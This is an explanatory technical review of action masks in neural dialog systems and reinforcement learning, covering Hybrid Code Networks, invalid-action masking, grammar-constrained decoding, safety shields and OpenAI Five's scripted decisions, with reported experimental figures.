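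The later trial of Conversation Learner covered three other support topics. Shukla and colleagues explain that the network and the old system usually gave the same replies because most customers followed the expected path. The network tended to do better when a customer phrased an answer in an unfamiliar way, where the old system repeated its question. Shukla and colleagues suggest the old system may have done better where its programmers had added special code to clean up or rewrite the customer's input.

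### Practice with a simulated caller

Williams and colleagues used the phone dialer to test the hybrid under reinforcement learning. They started some networks from random parameters and first trained others on one, two, five or ten example dialogs. Then they trained every network on calls with a simulated caller. To measure progress, they froze the policy and counted how many of 500 further simulated calls succeeded. They repeated the procedure 100 times to average out luck.

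Practice alone eventually produced a good policy, but even a few example dialogs made learning much faster. Removing the mask slowed learning. Williams and colleagues report this in one sentence, without figures, and note that it agrees with the earlier work on the AT&T voice dialer. One would expect this result, since a masked network doesn't need practice calls to learn that it cannot dial without a number.

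These results depend on the simulated caller, whose behavior followed about ten probabilities that the researchers set by hand. A real caller might be confused or impatient, or might want something other than a phone call.

### Requests from outside the domain

A user may ask a restaurant dialog system about the weather. The system can't help, but it should at least detect when it can't interpret a request. Shalyminov and Lee (2018), in *Improving Robustness of Neural Dialog Systems in a Data-Efficient Way*, built a test for this by inserting real requests about travel bookings, calendars, weather, navigation and buses into the Task 6 test dialogs.

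Each turn had a 20% chance of starting such an interruption, and each following turn had a 40% chance of continuing it. The correct reply was always a fallback action, "Sorry I didn't catch that. Could you please repeat?" When the interruption ended, the user's next restaurant request began with an apology such as "my mistake", which the researchers collected from Twitter and Reddit. The system was supposed to ignore the apology and answer the request.

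The ordinary Hybrid Code Network got 55.7% of turns right on the original Task 6, almost exactly the 2017 result. With the interruptions added, its overall accuracy fell to 43.8%, and it did not answer a single outside request correctly. The thesis Shalyminov (2020), *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems*, lists 58 actions in the training dialogs and 59 in the test with interruptions, so the training dialogs apparently contained no example of the fallback action. A network trained by imitation does not learn to choose an action that is missing from its examples, which explains why it failed on every outside request.

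A developer can't write examples of every outside request people might make. Turn dropout avoids the need for real examples. During training, the software picks some turns at random and replaces the user's sentence in each with random words from the vocabulary, keeping the length within the range of real sentences. It changes the correct action for those turns to the fallback and leaves everything else the same, including the context features and the rest of the conversation. The network learns to ask the user to repeat when the words make no sense in an otherwise normal conversation.

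Shalyminov and Lee tested turn dropout on the ordinary network and on a variational version, which learns to reconstruct the words of each sentence while learning to choose actions. The table gives the percentage of correct replies on the original Task 6 and on two kinds of turn in the new test.

| Network | Original Task 6 | Outside requests | Restaurant requests after an apology |
|---|---|---|---|
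| Ordinary | 55.7 | 0.0 | 45.5 |
| Ordinary, turn dropout | 56.3 | 75.4 | 25.7 |
| Variational | 53.3 | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| Variational, turn dropout | 56.5 | 53.0 | 40.7 |

With turn dropout, the ordinary network recognized three quarters of the outside requests and did as well as before on the original task. But its accuracy on restaurant requests that began with an apology fell from 45.5% to 25.7%. A sentence like "So sorry man I want a moderately priced restaurant" contains words that are rare in restaurant conversations, and a network trained to treat odd wording as a sign of an outside request can easily reject the whole sentence.

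The variational network, by contrast, kept nearly all its accuracy on the apologetic requests but recognized only about half of the outside ones. Its 56.5% on the original Task 6 was the best result in the study, although only 0.2 points above the ordinary network with the same training. Both networks' vocabulary already included the words in the outside requests. Shalyminov and Lee argue that commercial systems also have large vocabularies, but a request full of unknown words might produce different results.

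The researchers set every entry of the mask to one in these experiments, so no programmed restrictions applied. A mask alone would not have solved the problem. It could block a database search when the user had given no criteria, but the system would still have to detect that "Will there be frost in Durham next week?" has nothing to do with restaurants in order to choose the fallback.

Shalyminov tested a hand-written rule for detecting outside requests using an autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on restaurant conversations rebuilds unfamiliar sentences poorly, so a high error suggests an outside request. The rule chose the fallback whenever the error was higher than for any sentence in the training data. In the alternative design, the dialog network received the error as another input and was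 trained on artificial outside requests to learn how to use it.

The fixed rule rejected many ordinary restaurant requests, so its accuracy on the original Task 6 was only 31.3%, compared with 53.6% for the network that received the error as an input. Shalyminov also used the F1 score, which falls if a detector misses cases or raises false alarms, to measure how well each design detected outside requests. The rule scored 48.7 out of 100 and the learned design 73.4. Trying several thresholds on the test data, which a developer could not do in practice, raised the rule's score to only 63.9.

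The rule came closer to the learned design on a second set of restaurant bookings, with an F1 score of 71.5 against 74.7, but the learned design scored higher on all three datasets in the study. One reason is that it could use the rest of the conversation. "The north" is odd by itself but normal as an answer to a question about location, and a threshold on one number does not separate these cases.

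### Use in dialog toolkits

The design spread beyond Microsoft's tool. DeepPavlov later gave its version limited support for the configuration files of Rasa, another open-source toolkit, so that developers could write example conversations in a simple text format. In DeepPavlov's source code, the mask is optional and off by default, which leaves the choice of action to the network.

Pichl and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague made the mask central to their chatbot, Alquist. It competed in the 2018 Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for systems that can chat about popular topics. The team divided the conversation into many short sub-dialogues, each with its own small Hybrid Code Network. A designer drew each sub-dialogue as a graph of possible user messages and replies. Software then turned the graph into training examples and a mask, as in Conversation Learner. The mask blocked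 any reply that did not directly follow the previous reply in the graph. The team rarely changed these masks by hand.

The network in Alquist identified which branch the user's words belonged to. When the right branch depended on a fact outside the conversation, such as how many fans a writer had, Pichl and colleagues concluded that the network could not learn the decision and wrote an if-then rule instead.

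With this method, four people covered 27 topics in less time than five people had needed for 17 the year before, when they had written all the decision logic by hand. The team credits both the networks and a new graphical editor, so the networks' share of the gain is unknown. On 37,805 conversations about books from the previous year's chatbot, the best network reproduced 92.6% of replies and another version completed 68.0% of dialogs. These figures are far above those for Task 6, probably in large part because the old chatbot had followed a fixed graph and its replies fell into 30 types.

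## Action masks and shields in reinforcement learning

When Williams and colleagues removed the action mask from their phone dialer, it learned more slowly from practice calls, but they published no figures. Researchers have since measured the effect of masks in computer games, where only a tiny share of an agent's possible actions may be legal at any moment. Without a mask, an agent in such a game may learn nothing, but an agent trained with one may fail when it is removed. A mask that checks only the next action can also let an agent reach a state where every available action breaks a rule. A shield prevents this by using a model of the environment, so its guarantee depends on that model.

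### Why training still works with a mask

Huang and Ontañón (2020) prove in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* that code can change a policy's action probabilities without spoiling the training, even though policy gradient methods need a differentiable policy.

A network usually starts by giving each action a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. To mask an action, the software replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the softmax. This has practically the same effect as the mask formula.

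Huang and Ontañón illustrate how masking affects training with an example of four actions. Each has a score of 1, so without a mask each has a probability of 0.25. The agent picks the first action and receives a return of 1. The gradient for the chosen action's score is 1 minus its probability, and the gradient for any other score is minus that action's probability. The table shows the result with no mask and with the third action masked.

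| | First action (chosen) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, no mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability, third masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient, third masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Without the mask, the update raises the first score and lowers the other three. The mask replaces the third score with a constant, so that score no longer affects any probability and the update doesn't change it.

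In any given situation, the mask either leaves an action's score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the network and the mask together form a policy whose probabilities vary smoothly with the network's parameters, as the policy gradient theorem requires. The code that computes the mask can contain any number of if-statements, because its output depends on the situation and not on the parameters.

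The proof applies only if the software uses the masked probabilities both to choose actions and to compute the update. A programmer might easily mask the choice of action but calculate the gradient from the original probabilities. In the example, the agent would choose among three actions but learn from the unmasked gradient, which is 0.75 for the chosen action and −0.25 for each of the other three. This is the gradient of a different policy from the one that chose the action. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking and tested it alongside the correct version.

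### A strategy game with and without the mask

Their test used μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which players command units on a square grid. The agent had to harvest resources with a worker and carry them back to its base, earning one point for each harvest and one for each return. A game lasted at most 200 steps. At each step the agent chose a square containing the unit to command, a type of action, and details such as a direction or a target.

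The agent usually had only two units to command, the base and the worker. A randomly chosen square contains one of them 12.5% of the time on a 4 by 4 map, but only about 0.35% of the time (2 in 576) on a 24 by 24 map. On the larger map, an untrained agent would select a usable unit less than once per game on average, and would still have to pick a sensible action for that unit.

The mask marked the squares containing units the agent could command or attack. It did not cover the other parts of an action, so the agent could still order a worker to harvest in a direction where there was nothing to harvest. Huang and Ontañón compared masking with the usual alternative of letting the agent try invalid actions and subtracting points for them. They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 point. The table shows the average score over the last ten games of each of four training runs. For the penalty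 method, it shows the best of the four penalties on each map.

| Method | 4×4 map | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Best penalty | 40.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Naive mask | 59.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| Mask in training only | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

The masked agent earned the full 40 points from the nearby resources on every map. On the largest map, it found its first reward after 0.07% of the training steps and reached 40 points after about 18%. Penalties worked only on the smallest map, where one of the four penalty sizes did as well as the mask.

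The agents without a mask failed in different ways. On the largest map, the agent with a penalty of zero selected an invalid square in about 198 of the 200 steps. The agents that lost 0.01 or 0.1 points learned to avoid invalid squares but still earned almost nothing. A penalty of 1 point was too strong even on the smallest map, where the agent scored zero. Huang and Ontañón suggest that a large penalty discourages exploration. A designer who uses penalties therefore has to find a suitable size by trial and error, and none of the four sizes worked on the larger maps.

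Naive masking did better than one might expect from its faulty gradient. On the smallest map, the agent learned to cross to the other side and harvest more resources there. But its policy changed far more between updates than that of the correctly masked agent, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training steps to reach 40 points.

The experiment covered one simple task and 500,000 training steps, so it does not show that the other agents could never have learned. The agents also had different information, because the mask supplied a rule of the game that the programmer already knew, while the other agents had to discover it through experience.

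### How unmasked training suppresses useful actions

Learning is slow at first because an action picked at random is unlikely to be valid. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem that worsens as training goes on. An agent can learn to avoid an action before it reaches the place where it needs that action.

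The paper's example is a corridor that ends at a staircase. The agent must walk right to the stairs and then use the action "descend", which does nothing anywhere else. Each successful step along the corridor raises the score for "right" and lowers the scores for the other actions, including "descend". The network uses many of the same parameters in the corridor and at the staircase, so "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase before the agent has ever been there.

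Zabounidis and colleagues prove how fast this happens under two conditions. First, in every state the agent visits, the invalid action must be worse than the best valid one, so that training keeps pushing its score down. Second, the network's internal features for the visited states must overlap with those for the unseen state, so that the push carries over. If the agent has n actions and starts with equal probabilities, then after T updates

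π_T(a | s\*) ≤ exp(−K_T) / n

Here a is the action, s\* is the unseen state where it is valid, and K_T is the total suppression so far. The action's probability starts at 1/n and is now at most 1/n times exp(−K_T). The amount each update adds to K_T depends on the learning rate, how hard the update pushes the action down, and how much the features overlap. If these amounts stay roughly constant, the upper bound shrinks exponentially with the number of updates.

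Craftax, a game of exploration and crafting, has 43 actions, so the starting probability is about 2.3%. A total suppression of 1 lowers the limit to about 0.86%, and a total of 5.5 to just under 0.01%. Zabounidis and colleagues saw a drop of this size in the game. Within 50 million frames of unmasked training, the probability of descending at a staircase fell below 0.01%, and it stayed below 1% for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed between about 50% and 100%.

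The mask prevents the suppression because of the zero in the four-action example. While the agent is in the corridor, the mask blocks "descend", so the updates don't change that action's score. Suppression matters less for ordinary actions such as "right" and "left", since the agent can use them almost everywhere and soon relearns their value. The most vulnerable actions are rarely valid but essential, such as descending stairs or opening a door.

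Entropy regularization, a common way to keep a policy from becoming too narrow, rewards the agent for varying its choices. Zabounidis and colleagues show that this keeps the probability of a suppressed action above a minimum. It also makes the agent spend more of its steps on useless actions, so the designer has to give up some speed to get this protection.

The proof assumes that the network's features stay fixed and that the scores are a weighted sum of them, but in a deep network the features change during training. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore measured the overlap directly and found correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 between states where an action was valid and states where it was not. This supports the explanation but does not extend the proof to deep networks.

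Suppression can also be temporary. Once the Craftax agents visited staircases often enough, they relearned the value of descending. The largest network eventually scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, so the mask mainly saved training time. In a simpler version of the game, the same network scored 19.2 without the mask and 18.9 with it. But in μRTS, the agents without a mask never began to learn on the larger maps.

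### Dependence on the mask and learned replacements

When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the agent's score on the largest map fell from 40 to 17.4, and it selected an invalid square about 150 times per game (last row of the μRTS table). It still did far better than the agents trained with penalties, so it had learned something about which units to use.

The Craftax agents had no such fallback. The one that had scored 45.6 with its mask scored −0.9 without it. Training had never adjusted the network's scores for actions in situations where the mask blocked them, so those scores could take almost any value. The mask also blocked dangerous moves, such as walking into lava, which may explain why the agent's score fell so far.

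Sometimes the mask is available only during training. A simulator can determine exactly whether a robot's gripper is close enough to an object, but the real robot may have to judge this from its sensors. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict the mask while also training it to play. A small extra output for each action, trained on the true mask, estimates the probability that the action is valid, and the software allows the action if the estimate is above 0.5.

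Wrongly blocking "descend" at a staircase can end the agent's progress, while wrongly blocking an action it would never choose has no effect. The training method therefore gives more weight to prediction errors that would greatly change the agent's choices. With this weighting, the largest network scored 43.2 using its own predicted mask, compared with 21.2 under a standard method that ignores the effect on the agent's choices.

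The table gives the Craftax scores for three kinds of network. The first two columns of scores come from agents that never learned to predict the mask.

| Network | No mask in training | Mask only, then removed | With predictor, true mask | With predictor, predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 26.9 | −0.9 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | −0.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Recurrent and transformer layers | 43.9 | −0.9 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

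One agent scored 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with its predicted mask, a loss of about 11%. The same change lowered the recurrent network's score by about 4% and barely affected the network without memory. Zabounidis and colleagues report a 2% loss from deploying without the true mask, based on the scores of 43.2 and 43.9 in the last row, but the 43.9 belongs to an agent trained without any mask.

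In the largest network, the predictor reversed nearly all of the collapse but did no better than training without a mask. It did provide a separate record of which actions the network predicted were valid, which a developer can inspect and correct. Learning to predict validity also seems to have improved the network itself, since the score with the true mask rose from 45.6 to 48.8. In the network without memory, that score fell from 30.4 to 28.7.

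Unlike a programmed mask, a predicted mask cannot guarantee that forbidden actions are blocked. The predictors were about 99% accurate, but a predictor that always output "invalid" would be just as accurate for an action that is valid in only 1% of situations. A predictor can also mark a forbidden action as valid, which would let it through. For a rule such as the bank's login requirement, a developer would still want the code to check the real login status.

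### What a one-step mask leaves out

Even a correct mask can distort an agent's choices over several steps, as it did with the outputs "a" and "ba" in the example from Alpay and Senturk. Suppose an agent first chooses between two permitted actions, X and Y, and its network gives X a probability of 0.9 and Y 0.1. At the second step, the network gives the permitted actions a total probability of only 0.01 after X, compared with 0.9 after Y.

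A step-by-step mask allows both first choices, so the agent picks X 90% of the time. After X, the mask forces the agent to take a second step that the network gave a very low probability.

Another method is to let the network choose freely, discard every sequence that breaks a rule, and look at how the remaining sequences begin. This is called conditioning on the whole sequence being permitted, and it gives nearly the opposite result.

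| First choice | Probability | Chance of a permitted second step | Product | Share of permitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 9.1% |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 90.9% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.099 | 100% |

Without masking, 9.9% of sequences follow the rules, and about one in eleven of those begins with X. With masking, nine in ten of the sequences that follow the rules begin with X.

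Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, studied this distortion in language models, where a grammar determines which tokens can come next. The exact probability of a next token a is

q(a) = p(a)c(a) / Σ_b p(b)c(b)

where p(a) is the model's original probability and c(a) is the chance that the model, continuing freely after a, would produce a valid output. This is the mask formula with c(a) in place of the zeros and ones. A grammar mask sets c(a) to 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however improbable that ending is. Alpay and Senturk write the same result as the original probability multiplied by the ratio of the chances of a valid output after and before the token. For X, this is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099, or about 0.091.

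Park and colleagues tested the effect by asking the language model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1. Without a grammar, about 90% of its strings ended in 1. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string beginning with 1. With step-by-step masking, the share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model often began with 0, and the mask then forced it to write 00000, the only allowed string that begins with 0.

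Whether the exact probabilities are better depends on why the model's sequence was likely to break a rule. They are clearly better in the Mixtral example. But if a user needs answer X and the model tends to follow X with a forbidden punctuation mark, conditioning would usually replace X with Y because of the punctuation, whereas masking would keep X and correct the punctuation. The exact method follows the model's probabilities for complete outputs, which may not match what the user wants.

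### Correcting the distortion

The simplest exact method is to generate complete outputs without a mask and discard the invalid ones. This takes about ten attempts on average in the example with X and Y, but could take impractically many for a long program with a strict grammar. It also doesn't work for an agent whose actions have immediate effects, such as a robot, which cannot undo its first step after finding that the second is forbidden.

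Calculating c(a) directly is impractical for a language model too, because it means adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations. Park and colleagues developed an algorithm that starts as an ordinary mask and records how much probability the mask removed along each output it generates. Once it has generated 00000, its record shows that starting with 0 rarely leads to a valid string, so it makes that choice less likely next time. They prove that the results approach the exact probabilities as the number of samples grows. But *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that the algorithm can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge.

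A small learned model can make the correction with less computation. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, point out that the masking software already tracks its place in the grammar, for example whether it is in the middle of a word or inside a bracket. They generated 1,000 outputs without a mask for each grammar and trained a small network to predict, from this place and the proposed token, whether the finished output would be valid. This prediction estimates c(a). It changes only the probabilities of tokens that the mask allows, so every output still follows the grammar.

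Özgü and colleagues measured the remaining distortion by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The correction reduced the average divergence over 14 grammars for small formulas to between a fifth and a quarter of its value under plain masking. It took at most 1.25 times as long. Park and colleagues' algorithm took over five times as long as plain masking and did worse, although Özgü and colleagues had to stop it at 100 samples per grammar because it took so long. The correction was less reliable on four database queries, and plain masking did best on one of them.

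Another solution is to keep the mask and change the policy through reinforcement learning. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a language model on outputs that it generates under the mask, with a reward for each complete output. If sequences that begin with X tend to earn low rewards once the mask has forced the second step, training makes X less likely. This is sound because, as Huang and Ontañón showed, the masked process is itself a policy with a valid gradient. The training aims for high reward rather than the original model's probabilities, though a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from them.

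### How a shield looks ahead

A grammar mask ensures that a valid ending exists, but this is hard to guarantee in a game or a physical system, because the outcome also depends on events that the agent does not control. For example, a car approaching a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so a rule that only forbids driving over the edge would intervene too late.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) illustrate their method with a 100-liter hot water tank. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and tries to save energy. Each second, 1 to 2 liters flow in if the valve is open, and 0 to 1 liter flows out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

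The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, because an opened valve has to stay open for three seconds. From 93, three seconds at the maximum inflow and no outflow bring the level to 99, which is still safe. A mask that looked only one second ahead would allow the agent to open the valve at 97 liters, since the tank would hold at most 99 a second later, but the level could reach 103 before the valve could close. Likewise, the shield forbids closing the valve below 4 liters, since the tank could lose 3 liters before the agent could open it again.

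Software can compute these limits. The developer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the level always stays below 100", and describes how the environment can behave. The software combines the two into a game between the agent and the environment, in which the environment always makes the most harmful move that the description allows.

The software then looks for the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. It starts with all the states that break no rule and removes those from which the environment could force a violation at the next step, whatever the agent does. This may leave other states without a safe action, so it removes those too, and repeats the process until nothing changes. The shield allows an action only if every possible result is one of the remaining states. The game for the water tank had 602 states, and building the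 shield took less than a second.

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, which is an action mask calculated from future consequences. It can also check the agent's choice afterward and replace the chosen action only if it is unsafe, which works even with a network that can't be retrained. During training, the agent can also rank several actions by preference, and the shield uses the first safe one.

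When a shield replaces an agent's unsafe actions, the agent comes to depend on the shield, much as agents depended on the mask in the mask experiments. If training credits the agent's unsafe choice with the reward for the substitute action, the agent has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions. Penalizing the unsafe choice instead teaches the agent to avoid it, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training.

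### What a shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield guarantees correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that the agent never breaks the specified rules and always has at least one action available. This holds from the first training step, however badly the agent has learned so far. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the description could then lead to a violation, no matter what the agent did afterwards.

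Both properties depend on the description of the environment, called an abstraction, which can be very coarse. The one for the water tank omits energy use, which the agent has to learn about. But the abstraction must include everything the real environment can do that affects safety. If the inflow could reach 3 liters per second, opening the valve at 93 liters might cause an overflow. The shield also stops restricting the agent once it detects something the abstraction rules out, because the calculation counts such cases as won by the agent.

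A cautious developer can describe a wider range of behavior, but the shield may then block actions that are safe in the real environment. If the abstraction allowed an inflow of 5 liters per second, the shield would forbid opening the valve when the tank held more than 84 liters, even if the real inflow never exceeded 2 liters per second. Minimal interference therefore means that the shield blocks as little as possible given the description, and this may still be much more than the real environment requires.

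In the experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones. An unshielded agent learning to drive a simulated car around a block was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. In the water tank, both kinds of agent learned an efficient policy, but the shielded ones did so sooner. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen without affecting the score. These environments were all simulations with simple safety rules, and in the two grid worlds the researchers had an exact model. They consider the need for a model the method's main drawback.

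### Shields with an imperfect model

A shield that allows no risk at all is often too restrictive, as *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If every action has a tiny chance of causing an accident, such a shield may block them all. A probabilistic shield instead keeps the overall chance of a violation within a chosen limit, and each risky action counts toward that limit. With a limit of 5%, for example, an agent might take an action with a 20% risk a quarter of the time if its other options carried no risk.

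Such a shield requires the probability of each outcome, which in practice has to be estimated from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the estimates are imperfect. One type of shield treated the observed frequencies as exact. Another used a range for each probability and assumed the worst value within it.

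The difference is largest when data are scarce. If an action has caused no accident in ten trials, the observed frequency is zero, and the first shield treats the action as perfectly safe. A 95% confidence interval for that one probability, calculated with the study's formula, runs from zero to about 31%. After 1,000 trials without an accident, the upper end would be about 0.4%. The researchers used wider intervals so that, with 95% confidence, all of them would contain their true probabilities at the same time. If they all do, the shield provably keeps the risk below the limit.

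Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the shields in a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a version of *Pacman*, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With small and moderate samples, the shields built on observed frequencies often failed to keep the risk below the limit, although their agents earned high rewards. The shields built on ranges kept the risk within the limit throughout. Their agents earned lower rewards when data were scarce, but their results approached those of agents using a shield with a perfect model as the number of samples grew.

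In some cases the researchers could not build the cautious shield. In a slippery version of *Pacman*, small samples left the ranges so wide that no policy could meet the limit under the worst assumptions. A developer would then have to collect more data or accept more risk. The researchers collected their data in a simulator, where they could try every action in every state without harm. On a real machine, those trials could cause the accidents that the shield is meant to prevent.

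The test runs provide limited evidence about rare accidents, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes and three training runs. The case for the cautious shield rests mainly on the proof. The simpler shield's failures are more informative, since they were frequent enough to appear in such a small test.

Other researchers try to learn the model or the shield during operation. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates the model, the shield and the policy together, and aims to keep the agent safe while it is still collecting data. *ProSh* (2025) uses a critic, a learned function that estimates future risk, instead of an explicit model. Its formal guarantee covers only deterministic environments and depends on the critic's accuracy. The critic may be least accurate early in training, and *ProSh* suggests that future versions could add a safety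 margin that shrinks as the critic's estimates improve.

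## Game-playing agents: scripted actions and generated legality checks

The masked agents in μRTS and Craftax were research models playing simplified games. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions of the video game *Dota 2* in April 2019, had a far larger network and a similar filter on its actions, but left several decisions entirely to hand-written scripts. In AutoHarness, a method Google DeepMind published in March 2026, a language model writes the code that checks its own moves.

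### What OpenAI Five received

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each wins by destroying the other's main building. Each player controls a hero, a character with its own spells, and collects gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. A game takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per game. For comparison, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) puts a typical chess game at 80 moves.

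The network had about 159 million parameters, 84% of them in one LSTM layer, the same kind of recurrent network as in the phone dialer. Five copies ran at once, one for each hero, each with its own hidden state. The network learned by playing against itself over ten months. It faced its latest version in 80% of the training games and an older version in the rest.

At every step, software gave OpenAI Five about 16,000 numbers taken directly from the game rather than an image of the screen. These included the position, health and movement speed of up to 189 characters and buildings. Hand-written code also estimated a few facts that the game does not display, such as whether a particular enemy was attacking the hero. The software handled entity grounding by giving each unit a separate entry labeled with its type and team.

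Berner and colleagues gave the network game data instead of screen images because they wanted to study strategy, not vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. This gave the network an advantage over human players, who have to click around the map to see what it received all at once, but the researchers doubted that this affected the comparison much. They also simplified the game by allowing only 17 of its 117 heroes and removing items that let a player control several units.

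### Filters on a very large set of actions

An action in OpenAI Five had a main part, such as "attack" or a particular spell, and up to three further parts that specified a delay, a target unit and a position. With at most 30 main actions, 4 delays, 189 targets and 81 positions, the number of combinations was

30 × 4 × 189 × 81 = 1,837,080

Most of these actions were impossible or meaningless at any given moment. For many of the main actions, the programmers wrote a short filter that checked, for example, whether a spell was still recharging or whether a valid target was nearby. These filters served as an action mask, so the network chose among the actions that passed, an average of 8.1 in the games against the world champions.

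Like the mask in μRTS, the legality checks covered only part of each action. The network could still aim a spell at an invalid target, in which case the hero did nothing. The programmers also gave teleporting its own output for choosing a target, because heroes teleport much less often than they use combat spells. With a shared output, the many combat examples would have outweighed the few from teleporting.

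Berner and colleagues did not train a version without the filters, so nobody knows how much the filters contributed. Large experiments were so expensive that the team settled many details from preliminary tests or kept what was already there.

### The decisions that stayed in scripts

Scripts, rather than the network, controlled four sets of decisions. Heroes improved their spells in a fixed order and bought items from a fixed list. A simple rule kept roughly the most valuable items in the six slots where a hero could use them. Another script steered the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes.

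The scripts and the network used each other's outputs. The script determined what to buy, while the network received the next item on the list as an input and could choose "purchase" as an action when a hero stood near a shop. Human teams usually leave the purchase of shared items to their poorest players. To decide who should buy them, the script used a small extra output of the network that predicted how each hero's wealth would rank within the team at the end of the game.

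With fixed shopping lists, both teams would have bought the same items in every self-play game, and the network would have been unprepared for humans who bought something else. The software therefore removed some items at random from each hero's list and added others that human players often chose for that hero. The system used no other data from human games.

Code also chose the heroes before a game. There are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five from the pool of 17. The network had learned to estimate its chance of winning, so the researchers ran it on the first few frames of every pairing and stored the results. A search program then used these estimates to pick the hero with the best outcome, assuming the opponents would reply with their best choices.

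### Why the team stopped handing over decisions

At the start of the project, scripts controlled many more of the actions, and the team transferred control of these actions to the network one at a time. One was buyback, which spends gold to bring a dead hero back into the game immediately. At first, the network used buyback less well than the script had. Because the agent was playing against itself, its allies and opponents also used buyback badly, and it began adapting the rest of its strategy to such games. Its overall skill dropped significantly.

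The team solved this by slowly raising the share of training games in which the network controlled buyback from 0% to 100%. If the agent's skill fell, the team went back and tried again at a slower rate.

A new action could also fail because the agent quickly learned never to use it, even in the rare circumstances where it would have helped. The unmasked Craftax agents similarly learned not to descend. Berner and colleagues add that the agent may fail to learn, or may forget, other parts of the game that depend on using the action well.

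They thought each transfer raised the level of skill the agent could reach, but took engineering work and put existing skill at risk. They believed the agent would eventually have played better without the last four scripts. But it was already beating the best human players, so they saw no reason to remove the scripts and never tested the prediction.

A second training run suggests that the scripts were not limiting the agent at that point and that better training alone could still improve it a lot. The team trained a new network from scratch with the final version of the software, apparently including the four scripts. Training took about a fifth of the computing power used for the original network, and the new network won more than 98% of its games against the original.

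At one stage of training, the agents tended to move around as a group of five, so the programmers assigned each hero to certain areas of the map and deducted points for leaving them. A later comparison showed that this had provided little benefit.

The team also rewarded intermediate results, such as collecting gold or destroying a tower. In a small experiment that rewarded only winning, the agent learned much more slowly but still came to beat a fully scripted player consistently.

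### Results against human players

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The games lasted 38 and 21 minutes. Over the following week, OpenAI let the public play against the agent for four days, partly to find out whether unusual tactics could defeat it. The agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it a total of 42 times. People abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes as soon as both sides had chosen their heroes. Excluding those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

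Earlier versions had done worse. In August 2018 the agent lost two of three games to Team Secret, a professional team, and later that month it lost both its games at The International, the main annual tournament.

The researchers also wrote a fully scripted player, which did far worse than OpenAI Five and could defeat beginners but not amateurs. On their skill scale, a player choosing actions at random scores 0, and a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games. The scripted player scored about 105, while the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254. Scripts handled shopping and deliveries well enough for a winning team, but nobody had managed to write one that fought well enough.

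AlphaStar, a contemporary agent for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, handled similar decisions without a fixed script. According to Berner and colleagues, its training used statistics from human games to guide choices such as the order in which to construct buildings. This approach required human examples, whereas the *Dota 2* team had written a list.

### Illegal moves by language models

An invalid order in *Dota 2* delays a hero by a fraction of a second, but an illegal move in a chess contest can lose the game. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) reports that illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in a chess competition on Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where AI models play each other. Other models did better. In the platform's opening exhibition, most games ended in checkmate, although The Spectator's *LLM chess* called the standard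 of play "woeful".

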